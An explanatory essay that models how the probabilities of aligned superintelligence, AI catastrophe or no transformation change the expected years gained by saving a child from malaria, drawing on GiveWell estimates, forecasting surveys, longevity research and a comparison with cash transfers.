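# How the value of saving a life today depends on the outcome of advanced AI

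## How a life saved is valued, and where AI enters

Charities that prevent deaths often report their results as a cost per life saved, which is their spending divided by an estimate of the deaths it prevents. Donors use this figure to choose between charities, and they usually assume that the people they save will live ordinary lives. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) puts that assumption in doubt. Many researchers and forecasters expect machines more capable than people within decades, and some expect them within years. If that goes well, a child saved today might live much longer than anyone has yet lived because of advances in medicine, but if it goes badly, she might die with everyone else before growing up. The value of saving her therefore depends partly on how likely these outcomes are.

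Suppose someone gives about $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which funds bed nets, and the money saves a five-year-old in Zambia from dying of malaria. It helps to know where the $5,000 figure comes from before asking how AI affects the value of that donation.

### From nets to a life saved

It is a round number for the estimates in *Our Top Charities*, a page where GiveWell, an American nonprofit that evaluates charities, lists the four programmes it rates highest. In the September 2025 update, GiveWell estimates that the money it directed to AMF from 2022 to 2024 saved a life for every $5,500 on average. Its estimates of the cost per life saved for the other three are $4,500 for New Incentives, which pays families in northern Nigeria to bring babies for vaccination, $4,000 for Malaria Consortium's preventive medicine and $3,500 for Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A supplements.

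A net costs about $6 to provide, but saving a life costs thousands of dollars because nearly everyone the nets protect would have lived anyway, and nobody can tell in advance who would have died. GiveWell (2021) gives an example from Guinea, based on a grant it made in 2020, in which $4,500 paid for about 1,000 nets and their delivery. People used 79% of the nets, with 1.8 people to a net, so 1,431 people were protected. About 12 of them would have died each year from any cause. The nets prevented roughly 0.6 of those deaths a year and lasted 2.1 years, so they averted about 1.3 deaths. GiveWell reduced this to one because other funders would respond to the donation by moving some of their own money out of nets.

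The method has become more elaborate since. The worked example in GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2024), which explains a $96 million grant for nets in four African countries, follows $1 million spent in Nigeria:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cost of reaching one child under five | $20.20 |
| Children under five reached | about 49,500 |
| Of these, children who would otherwise have had no net (78%) | about 38,500 |
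| Years of protection from each net | 1.2 |
| Yearly chance that malaria kills an unprotected child | 0.68% |
| Cut in malaria deaths from the nets | 55% |
| Deaths of children under five averted | about 170 |

That works out at roughly $5,900 for each young child's death averted. The published cost per life saved is lower, about $4,300, mostly because the nets also protect older people. GiveWell expects the whole grant to avert about 17,000 deaths of children under five and 10,000 deaths of older children and adults. Two deductions partly offset this reduction in cost: 4% for problems particular to the charity, and 15% for money that other funders would have spent on the same nets, an effect GiveWell calls "funging".

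A cost per life saved counts every death equally, but GiveWell weights deaths by age when it compares programmes. It measures benefits in units, where one unit is the good done by doubling one person's consumption for a year. In GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), averting the death of a child under five is worth 116 units, and averting the death of someone over five is worth 73. The Zambian five-year-old is at the boundary, so saving her counts for 116 units the day before her fifth birthday and 73 soon afterwards, although she has almost the same amount of life ahead of her on both days. A smooth curve would avoid the jump, but someone would still have to judge how much an infant's death matters compared with an adult's. GiveWell has said that its weights rest on the personal values of its staff.

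The weights let GiveWell state its result as a multiple of the good done by giving the same money to poor households as cash. In the Nigerian example, preventing the 170 children's deaths alone makes nets about 6 times as good as cash, and accounts for half of the modelled benefit. Another 20% comes from preventing deaths at older ages, and 30% from higher adult income for children who avoid malaria. The full modelled benefit is therefore about 12 times that of cash. GiveWell then adds 53% for benefits and drawbacks outside the main model and takes off the same 4% and 15% as before, which brings the total to about 15 times cash.

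These numbers are uncertain. For the Nigerian malaria death rate, GiveWell gives a middle range of 0.34% to 1.02%, and varying that input alone moves the result from 7 to 22 times cash. Its staff also gave a 50% chance that by December 2026 they would have changed their estimate of the malaria death rate in the grant's countries by more than a quarter. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a webinar on how past grants turned out, the researcher Alex Cohen called such estimates "pretty noisy". The programme under discussion had turned out to be about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell had expected.

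The $5,000 figure is probably too low for Zambia. Malaria kills an estimated 0.26% of young children there each year, the lowest rate of any place in the 2024 grant. Using that rate in the Nigerian example, with nothing else changed, would multiply the cost of averting a child's death by 2.6. Zambian nets cost a little less than the others, at $3.85 delivered, but that offsets only a small part of the increase.

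Saving a life is cheaper in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, describes a $276 million grant that will send 92 million mosquito nets there over three years and, on GiveWell's model, avert 67,000 deaths. That is about $4,100 per death averted. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving is supplying $212 million and GiveWell the rest. Whether the nets do as well as predicted will depend partly on conditions in the country, where GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) notes poor logistics and a heightened risk of fraud. The round figure of $5,000 is good enough for what follows, since AI's effect on the value of a life can be far larger than any of these corrections.

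### What happens to the child afterwards

For almost as long as GiveWell has existed, donors have asked how long a person whose life is saved goes on to live. GiveWell's *What a "life saved" means*, a blog post more than 18 years old, begins with a board member who wondered whether someone saved in Africa was "just going to die of something else the next year". At the time, the usual estimate of the cost of saving a life was around $1,000. The usual answer to the board member's question is that someone who survives early childhood has most of a lifetime ahead. *On GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life*, an online discussion from 2021, includes an older estimate that a child saved at five has about a 50% chance of reaching 60, which makes the typical gain around 55 years. The calculations below use a gain of 60 years, which is slightly generous.

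All of this assumes a world that carries on much as it has. Superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, could change that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on its dangers, used the name Friendly AI for a superhuman AI that reliably acts for human good. "Aligned AI" is the usual term now. For the purpose of valuing a life, the possibilities reduce to three futures:

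- **Good outcome.** Aligned superintelligence arrives while the child is alive. Poverty and most disease might then go quickly, and ageing might become treatable.
- **AI catastrophe.** AI kills everyone, including the child, some years after the donation saved her.
- **No transformation.** Neither happens within an ordinary lifetime, and she lives about as long as GiveWell's donors have always supposed.

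The three outcomes have probabilities p_G, p_D and p_N, which add up to 1. These categories are crude, since an AI that took power and left people alive would fit none of them, and neither would a superintelligence whose benefits never reached Zambia. The calculation can account for the second case by lowering the chance that the child benefits, but the first has to go in whichever category seems closest.

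How much the three futures matter also depends on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, only the well-being of particular people matters, here those already alive. This view counts in full both the centuries the child might live and the loss to her if AI kills her at twenty. It does not count people who would never be born because of a catastrophe. Someone with this view may still care a great deal about AI risk, because a catastrophe would kill billions of people who are alive now.

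On an impersonal view, total wellbeing matters no matter who has it, so additional future people count too. The worst part of a catastrophe is then usually the loss of all later generations. This makes it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The formula below counts only the years of one child who already exists. Those years are most of what matters about saving her to a person-affecting donor, but an impersonal donor would also count her descendants and everyone else's.

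### The expected years gained

Write V for the number of years that the donation adds to the child's life, averaged over the three futures:

V = p_G·s·L_G + p_N·L_N + p_D·L_D

Here L_G, L_N and L_D are the years she gains in the good outcome, in no transformation and in a catastrophe. The remaining term, s, is the chance that she lives to see AI arrive and gets its benefits. She could miss out by dying of something else first or by living somewhere the new medicine never reaches. An early death is fairly unlikely for a healthy five-year-old if AI comes soon, but any estimate of whether the medicine would reach her is a guess about politics and prices.

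The formula omits the few years gained by people who die before AI arrives. With the numbers below, this error is less than half a year.

The inputs in this example are invented. The probabilities are 0.3 for the good outcome, 0.5 for no transformation and 0.2 for catastrophe. AI arrives in 15 years, so L_D is 15. The child has a 0.9 chance of seeing it and benefiting. An ordinary life gives her 60 more years, and the good outcome gives her 1,000, which is a placeholder for a very long life and is not based on any record of human lifespans.

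| Future | Calculation | Years | With no life extension (L_G = 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 0.3 × 0.9 × 1,000 | 270 | 16.2 |
| No transformation | 0.5 × 60 | 30 | 30 |
| AI catastrophe | 0.2 × 15 | 3 | 3 |
| **V** | | **303** | **49.2** |

So V is about 303 years instead of the usual 60, and about 89% of it comes from the good outcome. The donation buys a year of life for about $17, compared with the usual $83. But V is an average, and the child is unlikely to get about 303 years. On these inputs, she has a 27% chance of a thousand years and a 73% chance of an ordinary lifespan or less. A donor who distrusts small or moderate chances of enormous payoffs will therefore distrust V.

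The right-hand column shows how much the result depends on that one placeholder. If aligned superintelligence arrives and does everything except lengthen life, V falls to about 49 years, so AI has made saving the child worth less than the usual 60. A year of life then costs about $102. Nearly all of the loss comes from the catastrophe, which has a probability of 0.2 and would shorten her life by 45 years, and the rest comes from s.

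With these probabilities, V equals 60 when L_G is 100. AI therefore leaves the expected value of saving a five-year-old unchanged if the good outcome gives her only 40 years beyond the usual 60, taking her to about age 105. If it gives her more than that, the expected value rises.

### Current estimates of the odds

The probabilities in that example were invented, and real forecasts would support quite different ones.

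Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, will arrive differ by nearly two decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. In July 2026, the prediction site Metaculus showed August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the first fully general one, with each date based on about 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, reports much later dates. The median answer was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it comes by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly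 non-physical occupation.

Some evidence favours the earlier dates. The institute noted in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the formula requires the date when AI either kills everyone or starts delivering radically better medicine, and none of these dates is quite that. Either event could come well after a system first counts as general.

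Changing the arrival date alone has little effect on V, which in the worked example is about 301 if AI arrives in 6 years and about 305 if it arrives in 24. Timelines matter more through the other terms. A later arrival lowers s, because the child has more time to die of something else, and raises p_N, the chance that she lives out her life without AI arriving. At face value, the institute's 80% leaves at least 20% for no transformation. The true share should be higher, because AGI might arrive only in the last years of the century, or change less than people expect. A p_N of 0.5 is therefore on the cautious side of that survey but not wildly out of line with it.

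Estimates of p_D vary much more. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), RAND, an American research organisation, examined how extinction might physically happen. It concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause and that even a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going very badly, which is a wider category than everyone dying. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. These are the positions of individuals and one institute, so they are weak evidence of how opinion is distributed between the extremes.

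For the chance that AI causes human extinction, people still tend to cite two older studies, both of which predate the AI systems of the past two years. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (Karger et al., 2023), 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on the risks being forecast debated one another and then gave final estimates. The superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%. The two groups disagreed more on this question than on any other in the tournament, and months of debate did not bring them together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%, and the mean was about 9%. The survey's question was worded more loosely than the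 tournament's, which may explain part of the difference.

The 0.2 in the worked example is well above all four of those survey figures and a little below Amodei's. Suppose p_D is instead the superforecasters' 0.38%. If the probability taken from catastrophe goes to no transformation, V rises only from 303 to about 312. If it goes to the good outcome, V rises to about 477. Each percentage point moved from the good outcome to catastrophe lowers the child's expected years by about 9, while each point moved from no transformation to catastrophe lowers them by less than half a year.

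The value of her rescue therefore depends on both the risk of catastrophe and what the forecaster expects to happen if there is no catastrophe. The surveys above are much less useful for the second. Two people who agree that p_D is 5% can reach estimates of V that differ severalfold if one expects superintelligence to arrive and go well and the other expects it not to arrive at all. This difference matters little to a donor who does not believe in very long lives. With L_G at 60, an extra percentage point of catastrophe risk reduces the child's expected life by about 0.4 years, whichever other future becomes less likely as a result.

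## How long a rescued person might live if AI goes well

Most of V in the worked example came from two guesses, the thousand years of life in the good outcome (L_G) and the 0.9 chance that the child is alive to live them (s). Serious estimates of L_G run from little more than an ordinary lifetime to well over a thousand years, and whether AI raises or lowers the value of saving her can depend on where in that range L_G falls.

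### The 1,400-year estimate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the highest of these estimates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he works out when people alive today should want superintelligence launched. Healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries have a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying each year. Bostrom supposes that new medicine would keep everyone's annual risk at about 0.07%, whatever their age.

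Someone with the same chance m of dying every year will live another 1/m years on average, just as someone rolling a die until a six comes up will need six rolls on average. With an annual risk of 0.0007, the average is about 1,430 years, which Bostrom rounds to 1,400. About a tenth of people would die within 150 years and half within 990, while another tenth would live more than 3,290.

Bostrom calls the figure conservative, because accidents and other external causes account for most deaths at that age and superintelligence could prevent many of them. But it could also be much too high. An extra 0.1% annual risk of death from war or some other disaster would cut it from 1,400 years to about 590. The figure is also based on the death rate in rich countries. If ageing stopped in Zambia but other dangers still killed, say, 0.25% of young adults a year, they could expect to live 400 years.

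He also gives a low case, in which AI adds only 20 years to the 40 that an average person has left, perhaps because medicine never treats ageing itself. For the five-year-old, adding 20 years to the usual 60 gives an L_G of 80. The table keeps the probabilities and the s of 0.9 from the earlier example and changes only L_G.

| What happens in the good outcome | L_G | V |
|---|---|---|
| She gains 20 extra years | 80 | 55 |
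| She lives to 150 | 145 | 72 |
| The earlier placeholder | 1,000 | 303 |
| Ageing stops | 1,400 | 411 |

In the low case, V is below the 60 years she would have without AI. Living to 150 raises V only modestly. V is very large only if medicine stops or nearly stops ageing.

Even a small chance of the full 1,400 years can matter to a donor. Suppose the good outcome brings either the low case or the full 1,400 years. A 1.5% chance of the longer life is then enough to raise V back to 60, and a 10% chance raises it to about 90.

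### Could medicine get that far?

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) makes the best-known case that AI could speed up medicine this much. In it, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He imagines AI doing the whole job of a research biologist, including inventing methods and directing experiments as well as analysing data. Amodei has worked as a biologist, though he also runs a company that sells AI.

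Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make most of them, often years after they first became possible. Amodei infers that the main shortage is of skill, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

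If AI goes well, Amodei expects a human lifespan of about 150. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so he describes another doubling as "on trend". That comparison is weak because much of the earlier rise came from preventing deaths in childhood, and once few children die there is little more to gain that way. Amodei accepts that slowing ageing would take quite different treatments.

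An adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, a pattern the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. If medicine halved the risk at every age, people would reach the old level of risk eight years later and gain only about eight years of life. Cutting the risk by 90% would add about 27 years. Cures for nearly every disease would therefore give something close to Bostrom's low case, as long as the risk kept doubling. Medicine would have to stop the doubling for people to reach 1,400 years.

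S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher, compares treating the diseases of old age to Whac-a-Mole, with the moles coming up faster the longer people live. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* describes his study of death rates from 1990 to 2019 in eight of the longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Gains in life expectancy slowed in almost all of them. Even in Hong Kong, he and his colleagues expect only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.

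Forecasts for people already alive support the same conclusion. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) covers people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Life expectancy in the longest-lived country had risen by about 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. Under six forecasting methods, the later gain is 0.22 to 0.29 years, and no birth year reaches an average of 100. More than half of the slowdown occurs because there was little left to gain from reducing deaths under the age of five. When the researchers doubled the forecast pace of improvement for Switzerland, the gain per birth year rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years, still well below the 0.52 in the earlier period.

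Some evidence counts against a ceiling. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) compared 450 regions of western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Gains in life expectancy slowed sharply in the regions where it was lowest but held roughly steady in those where it was highest. In the record-holding region, life expectancy rose by an average of 82 days a year for men and 49 for women. But a century at that pace would add only about 22 years for men and 13 for women. Even this optimistic trend leads to something like Bostrom's low case, so the demographers' dispute over a ceiling has little bearing on the 1,400-year figure.

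Olshansky makes an exception for new technologies that address ageing itself, and animal research gives some reason to think these are possible. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay on ageing research, reports that silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of worms. Amodei cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. Nobody has shown anything comparable in people, and ageing may involve too many processes for one drug to treat. The essay discusses insulin signalling, worn-out cells that inflame their neighbours, and changes in how cells read their genes, each of which might need its own treatment. Some biologists regard ageing as an accumulation of random molecular damage, which would be even harder to repair.

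However, the treatments would not all have to arrive at once. *Escape Velocity*, by the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004), argued that modest success could lead to much larger advances. If each round of therapy keeps people alive long enough to receive the next, there may be no fixed limit to how long they live. A five-year-old is well placed to benefit because she has decades to wait for the first round. Amodei thinks this may be possible once lifespans reach 150, but adds that there is no guarantee it is biologically possible.

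AI's contributions to medicine so far are much more modest. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), the candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, on which American regulators should decide in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts as discovered by AI. Rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease that Insilico Medicine (2026) designed with generative AI, is further from approval. In an earlier trial with 71 patients, described in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, patients taking 60 mg daily gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. In September 2026, the company began a trial with a target of 320 patients. Approval would take another three to four years if all goes well.

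The wider record of AI-discovered drugs is mixed. According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), a 2024 analysis found that 80% to 90% of them passed the first phase of trials, which mostly tests safety, but only 40% passed the second, which tests whether a drug seems to work. That second-phase rate is about the same as for other drugs. The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt offered one explanation at a conference in Shanghai: "we don't have good computer models for patients". These drugs came from software far weaker than the AI that Amodei has in mind, so their record is a poor guide to what superintelligence could do, though it does suggest that finding promising molecules faster is not enough.

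Trials of treatments for ageing could be slower still, because waiting to see whether people live longer takes decades. Amodei suggests finding reliable signs of ageing in the body that researchers could measure within months. Insilico reports that rentosertib lowered patients' "biological age" on six such measures, but nobody yet knows whether a lower score means a longer life. Treatments might arrive while the child is young if researchers have a fast, reliable measure, but otherwise she could be old before anyone knew which of them worked.

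### Would the treatments reach Zambia?

A treatment available in Boston doesn't help a child in rural Zambia until someone pays for it and delivers it. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He is less sure of this than of the science, since better biology can't solve corruption and weak institutions.

HIV drugs are a useful precedent because they turned a fatal disease into one that people could live with for decades. Combination therapy became standard in rich countries in 1996, when it cost over $10,000 a year. The Indian company Cipla offered it for $350 a year in 2001, and new international funds then began to pay for treatment on a large scale. Even so, the World Health Organization estimated that at the end of 2003 only about 400,000 of the six million people who needed the drugs in poorer countries were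 receiving them. Zambia's public clinics began large-scale treatment in 2004. By 2016, about half of all people with HIV worldwide were on treatment.

Covid vaccines arrived much faster but were shared no more equally. A year after the first approvals in rich countries, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

A delay of eight or twenty years was disastrous for people with HIV, because untreated HIV usually kills within about a decade. A young person has much longer before she is likely to die of ageing. If AI arrives when the child is 20 and treatment reaches her at 40, she will probably still be alive. If treatment doesn't reach her until she is 60, she has only about an even chance of living to receive it, by the older survival estimate in the first section, so s cannot be much above 0.5. At 60 she would also need a treatment that could restore her health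 as well as slow further decline.

The larger danger for a rescued person is that a treatment for ageing never reaches her, or reaches her and then stops. A vaccine that people need only once is relatively easy to deliver, but HIV drugs work only while patients keep taking them. When the United States froze much of its foreign aid in early 2025, HIV clinics in several African countries had to cut services. If people needed a treatment for ageing every year, someone would have to keep supplying it for centuries.

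Suppose the child has an even chance of getting lasting access, which halves s from 0.9 to 0.45. The good outcome then adds 0.3 × 0.45 × 1,000, or 135 years, to V. The simple formula ignores the ordinary life she still has if she is left out. Those years made little difference when s was 0.9, but here they add 0.3 × 0.45 × 60, or about 8. With the 33 years from the other two futures, V is about 176, compared with 303 before. Access therefore matters a great deal, but an even chance of it still leaves V well above 60 if people who get treatment live for a thousand years.

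### Old and young

Donors usually prefer to save the young because they have more life left. Very long lives could weaken that preference. If advanced AI arrives in ten years and gives everyone still alive another thousand years, a 60-year-old and a five-year-old who both live to see it would gain almost the same number of years from being saved today.

The 60-year-old is less likely to live that long, and her s falls much faster than the child's if treatment is slow to reach them. In the example below, AI arrives in ten years and the three futures have the same probabilities as before. The survival figures are rough assumptions. Without AI, the child would gain 60 years and the 60-year-old about 17, so saving the child would be worth 3.5 times as much.

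| Years until treatment reaches them | Child still alive | Adult still alive | V for the child | V for the adult | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 75% | 326 | 236 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 95% | 35% | 317 | 117 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 91% | 5% | 305 | 30 | 10 |

If treatment comes as soon as AI does, the value of saving the child relative to saving the adult falls from 3.5 to 1.4. The ratio returns to 3.5 if the wait for treatment is about 23 years in total, and rises above that if the wait is longer. A donor who expects superintelligence within ten years but slow progress in getting medicine to Zambia should therefore prefer saving the young more strongly than usual.

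The result also depends on Bostrom's assumption that the treatment reverses ageing. If it only stopped further ageing, a 70-year-old with a 4% yearly risk of death would keep that risk and could expect 25 more years, while someone who stopped ageing at 20 might expect centuries.

If treatment did come quickly and restore youth, charities that save adults would look better by comparison. Under the age weights in GiveWell's 2024 grant for nets, preventing deaths after age five accounts for 27% of the total value of preventing deaths. With equal weights, it would account for 37%. This change is small for nets, but it would be larger in a comparison between an infant vaccine and a heart disease treatment.

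### Is a thousand years worth a thousand times one?

So far, every year has counted equally, so gaining a thousand years is worth nearly 17 times as much as gaining the usual 60. But Bostrom points out that most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double the rest of their life or end it at once, which suggests that they value later years less than earlier ones.

Bostrom models the declining value of extra years with a standard formula from economics, in which the value of a life of L years is proportional to L^(1−γ). A higher γ makes extra years lose value faster. He takes 0.26 as typical of estimates in health economics, and at that γ a thousand years is worth about eight times the ordinary gain from saving a life. The logarithmic curve used later in the comparison with cash would reduce this multiple further.

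Discounting has a much larger effect. If a donor gives each year slightly less weight than the one before, further centuries eventually add almost nothing. At a 3% discount rate, an endless life is worth 33 undiscounted years, while the ordinary 60 years are worth about 28. The table applies each method to the child, using the original inputs with L_G at 1,000. The last column shows the value of saving her relative to a world without AI.

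| How later years count | 1,000 years, in ordinary gains of 60 | Value of saving her (ordinary = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All years equal | 16.7 | 5.0 |
| Diminishing value (γ = 0.26) | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| 1.5% discount rate | 1.7 | 1.02 |
| 3% discount rate | 1.2 | 0.91 |

With a 3% discount rate, AI reduces the value of saving the child to 0.91 times what it usually is, even though she has a 27% chance of living for a thousand years. The chance that she dies in a catastrophe at 20 outweighs the discounted value of the distant centuries. Doubling the quality of life after AI arrives, as Bostrom does in one of his models, raises the figure to about 1.1.

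Whether to discount at all is a moral question. The formula already includes the chance that the rescued person dies before the later years arrive, so the discount rate has to mean that a year of her life matters less just because it comes later. At a 3% rate, a year of her life five centuries from now is worth less than a millionth of a year today. Many people prefer to have good things soon, but she would be unlikely to agree with that valuation when the year came. That seems a good reason for a donor deciding how much her life is worth to use a much lower rate.

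On another view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. AI would then offer the child hardly any extra years that count, so the risk of catastrophe would outweigh the possible gain and V would fall below 60. The usual preference for saving the young would also return, since the 60-year-old has only about ten years left before 70.

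Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that very old people can value their remaining time highly, but it cannot show what the eighth century of a healthy life would be worth.

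### How bad it is to die at five

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would eventually bore anyone whose character stayed the same. If her character changed enough to keep life interesting, it would be less clear why she should care now about living it. Philosophers who disagree about why death is bad also disagree about how much this second problem matters.

On the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel defended in a 1970 essay, death is bad for someone because it takes away the good life she would otherwise have had. How bad it is depends on how much good life she loses, even if she would have changed greatly over that time. If a five-year-old and a 60-year-old would each have had another thousand good years, their deaths are about equally bad.

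In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan argues that the loss from a death also depends on how closely the person who dies is connected to her future self through memory, character and plans. He calls the value of her future, weighted by that connection, her time-relative interest in living. His account explains why many people think a 20-year-old's death is worse than a newborn's, although the newborn loses more years.

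To support it, he imagines a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill her within five years. A cure would give her about 60 more years of happy life but erase her memory and radically change her personality. Many people would hesitate to take it, which is hard to explain if the number of good years is all that matters.

McMahan gives no rate at which these connections fade. Suppose, for illustration, that they weaken by half every 50 years. Even an endless life would then count for only about 72 years from the person's present standpoint, and the ordinary 60 years would count for about 41. The effect is like that of a 1.4% discount rate, but here a distant year counts for less only because the person living it would have so little in common with her now.

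On McMahan's view, if a five-year-old and a 60-year-old would each live for another thousand years, the 60-year-old's death could be worse. The five-year-old has few settled plans and will keep few memories of being five, so she is less connected to her adult self than the 60-year-old is to herself at 70.

The main difficulty for this view is that it judges the child's future from her standpoint as a five-year-old. If she survives, she will be 300 one day, with as much reason to want to go on living as anyone has now, and she can reach that age only if she is saved at five. She would also have changed gradually, unlike the patient in McMahan's example, who loses everything at once. Someone who thinks gradual change preserves what matters can accept McMahan's verdict on the cure and still count most of the thousand years, whereas someone who thinks only direct connections matter should count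 perhaps the first century or two and treat the rest almost as someone else's life.

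## Saving a child or giving cash to poor families

A longer expected life for the child matters to a donor only if it changes where the money should go. The usual alternative to nets is cash. GiveDirectly, an American nonprofit, sends poor households in Africa about $1,000 each to spend as they like. In *Cleo Nardo's Quick takes*, a page of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nardo argues that anyone who expects superintelligence reasonably soon should prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to GiveDirectly.

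Nardo compares spending $5,000 to save the Zambian five-year-old with using it to send a year's salary to each of five families in Kenya, and supposes that a donor who has never thought about AI is indifferent between the two. Nardo argues that this donor has underestimated how long and how well the child might live. The donor has also overestimated what the cash does, because a better decade is a small part of a life that may be very long and very good.

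### The sums

Nardo measures how well a life goes by adding up its welfare over every year and taking the natural logarithm of the total. On this scale every doubling counts the same, so going from 5 units to 10 is as good as going from 500 to 1,000. The benefit of a gift is the change it makes to the logarithm. Only people who already exist count, so this is a person-affecting model.

Nardo acknowledges that the inputs are invented. An ordinary life lasts 80 years, with one unit of welfare a year. With probability p, superintelligence arrives in 50 years, after which people enjoy 1,000 units a year and live to age 1,000. The cash goes to ten adults, two per family, and gives each one extra unit a year until they die or superintelligence arrives.

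| | Lifetime welfare without the gift | With the gift | Change in logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, no superintelligence | 5 | 80 | 2.77 |
| Child, superintelligence | 5 | 950,050 | 12.15 |
| One cash recipient, no superintelligence | 80 | 160 | 0.69 |
| One cash recipient, superintelligence | 950,050 | 950,100 | 0.000053 |

For all ten recipients, the cash is worth 6.93 without superintelligence and 0.00053 with it. The expected benefits are therefore:

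Child: 2.77 + 9.38p

Cash: 6.93 − 6.93p

Saving the child is worth more than giving the cash if p is above about 0.255, and less if p is below that. At p = 0.5, saving the child is worth 7.46 and giving the cash is worth 3.47. If superintelligence is certain, saving the child is worth 23,000 times as much as giving the cash.

The argument began by supposing that the donor was indifferent before thinking about AI, but in the model cash is 2.5 times as good at p = 0. Saving the child multiplies her lifetime welfare by 16, which is four doublings, so it is worth as much as doubling the lifetime welfare of four other people. With four cash recipients instead of ten, the two gifts are therefore equal at p = 0, and any increase in p raises the value of saving the child and lowers the value of the cash. A donor who starts out indifferent should therefore save the child at any positive p. The threshold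 of 0.255 applies to a donor who starts out thinking that cash is 2.5 times as good.

### What the logarithm does

If welfare counts in full, without the logarithm, saving the child is worth 75 units in an ordinary future and 950,045 with superintelligence, while the cash is worth 800 and 500 respectively. The break-even p falls to about 0.0008, or one chance in 1,300. The logarithm therefore favours cash, because it shrinks the child's enormous gain to a size comparable to a modest gain for ten people.

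Removing the logarithm has the opposite effect for a donor who is certain of superintelligence (p = 1). The child's advantage falls to about 1,900 to one, from 23,000 to one with the logarithm. This is because adding 50 units to a life that already contains 950,050 barely changes its logarithm, but the 50 units count in full when units are simply added up.

Most of the child's 12.15 comes from better years rather than additional ones. If superintelligence made life 1,000 times better but people still died at 80, saving her would be worth 8.70 and the break-even p would be 0.32. If it let people live to 1,000 at today's quality of life, saving her would be worth 5.30 and the break-even p would be 0.46. So a donor who doubts that medicine can stop ageing can still accept much of the argument, provided AI makes ordinary lives enormously better. The earlier calculations of V counted only years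 and omitted quality of life.

A more basic doubt is whether to take the logarithm of consumption over a whole lifetime. Doing so implies that a year of hunger matters less to someone who will be rich for centuries afterwards. Some people find that natural, because a hard year in youth can seem unimportant later. Others will say the hunger is just as bad while it lasts. GiveWell's method fits the second view, since it values consumption one year at a time. On that view, superintelligence in 50 years does not reduce the value of a gain that ended 40 years earlier, so the argument rests entirely on what the child gains.

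### Who lives to see it

The model assumes that everybody survives for 50 years. But a child saved at five has only a little better than an even chance of living to 55, based on the older estimate that half of such children reach 60.

The cash recipients are less likely than the child to live until superintelligence arrives. If ordinary lives end at 80, any recipient who is over 30 now will die before then, so the cash is worth its full 0.69 to them whatever AI does later. The table shows the break-even p when fewer people live long enough. It is generous to assume that the child still gets the ordinary 2.77 if she misses superintelligence.

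| Recipients who live to see superintelligence | Child certain to see it | Child has an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Five | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| None | 0.44 | 0.89 |

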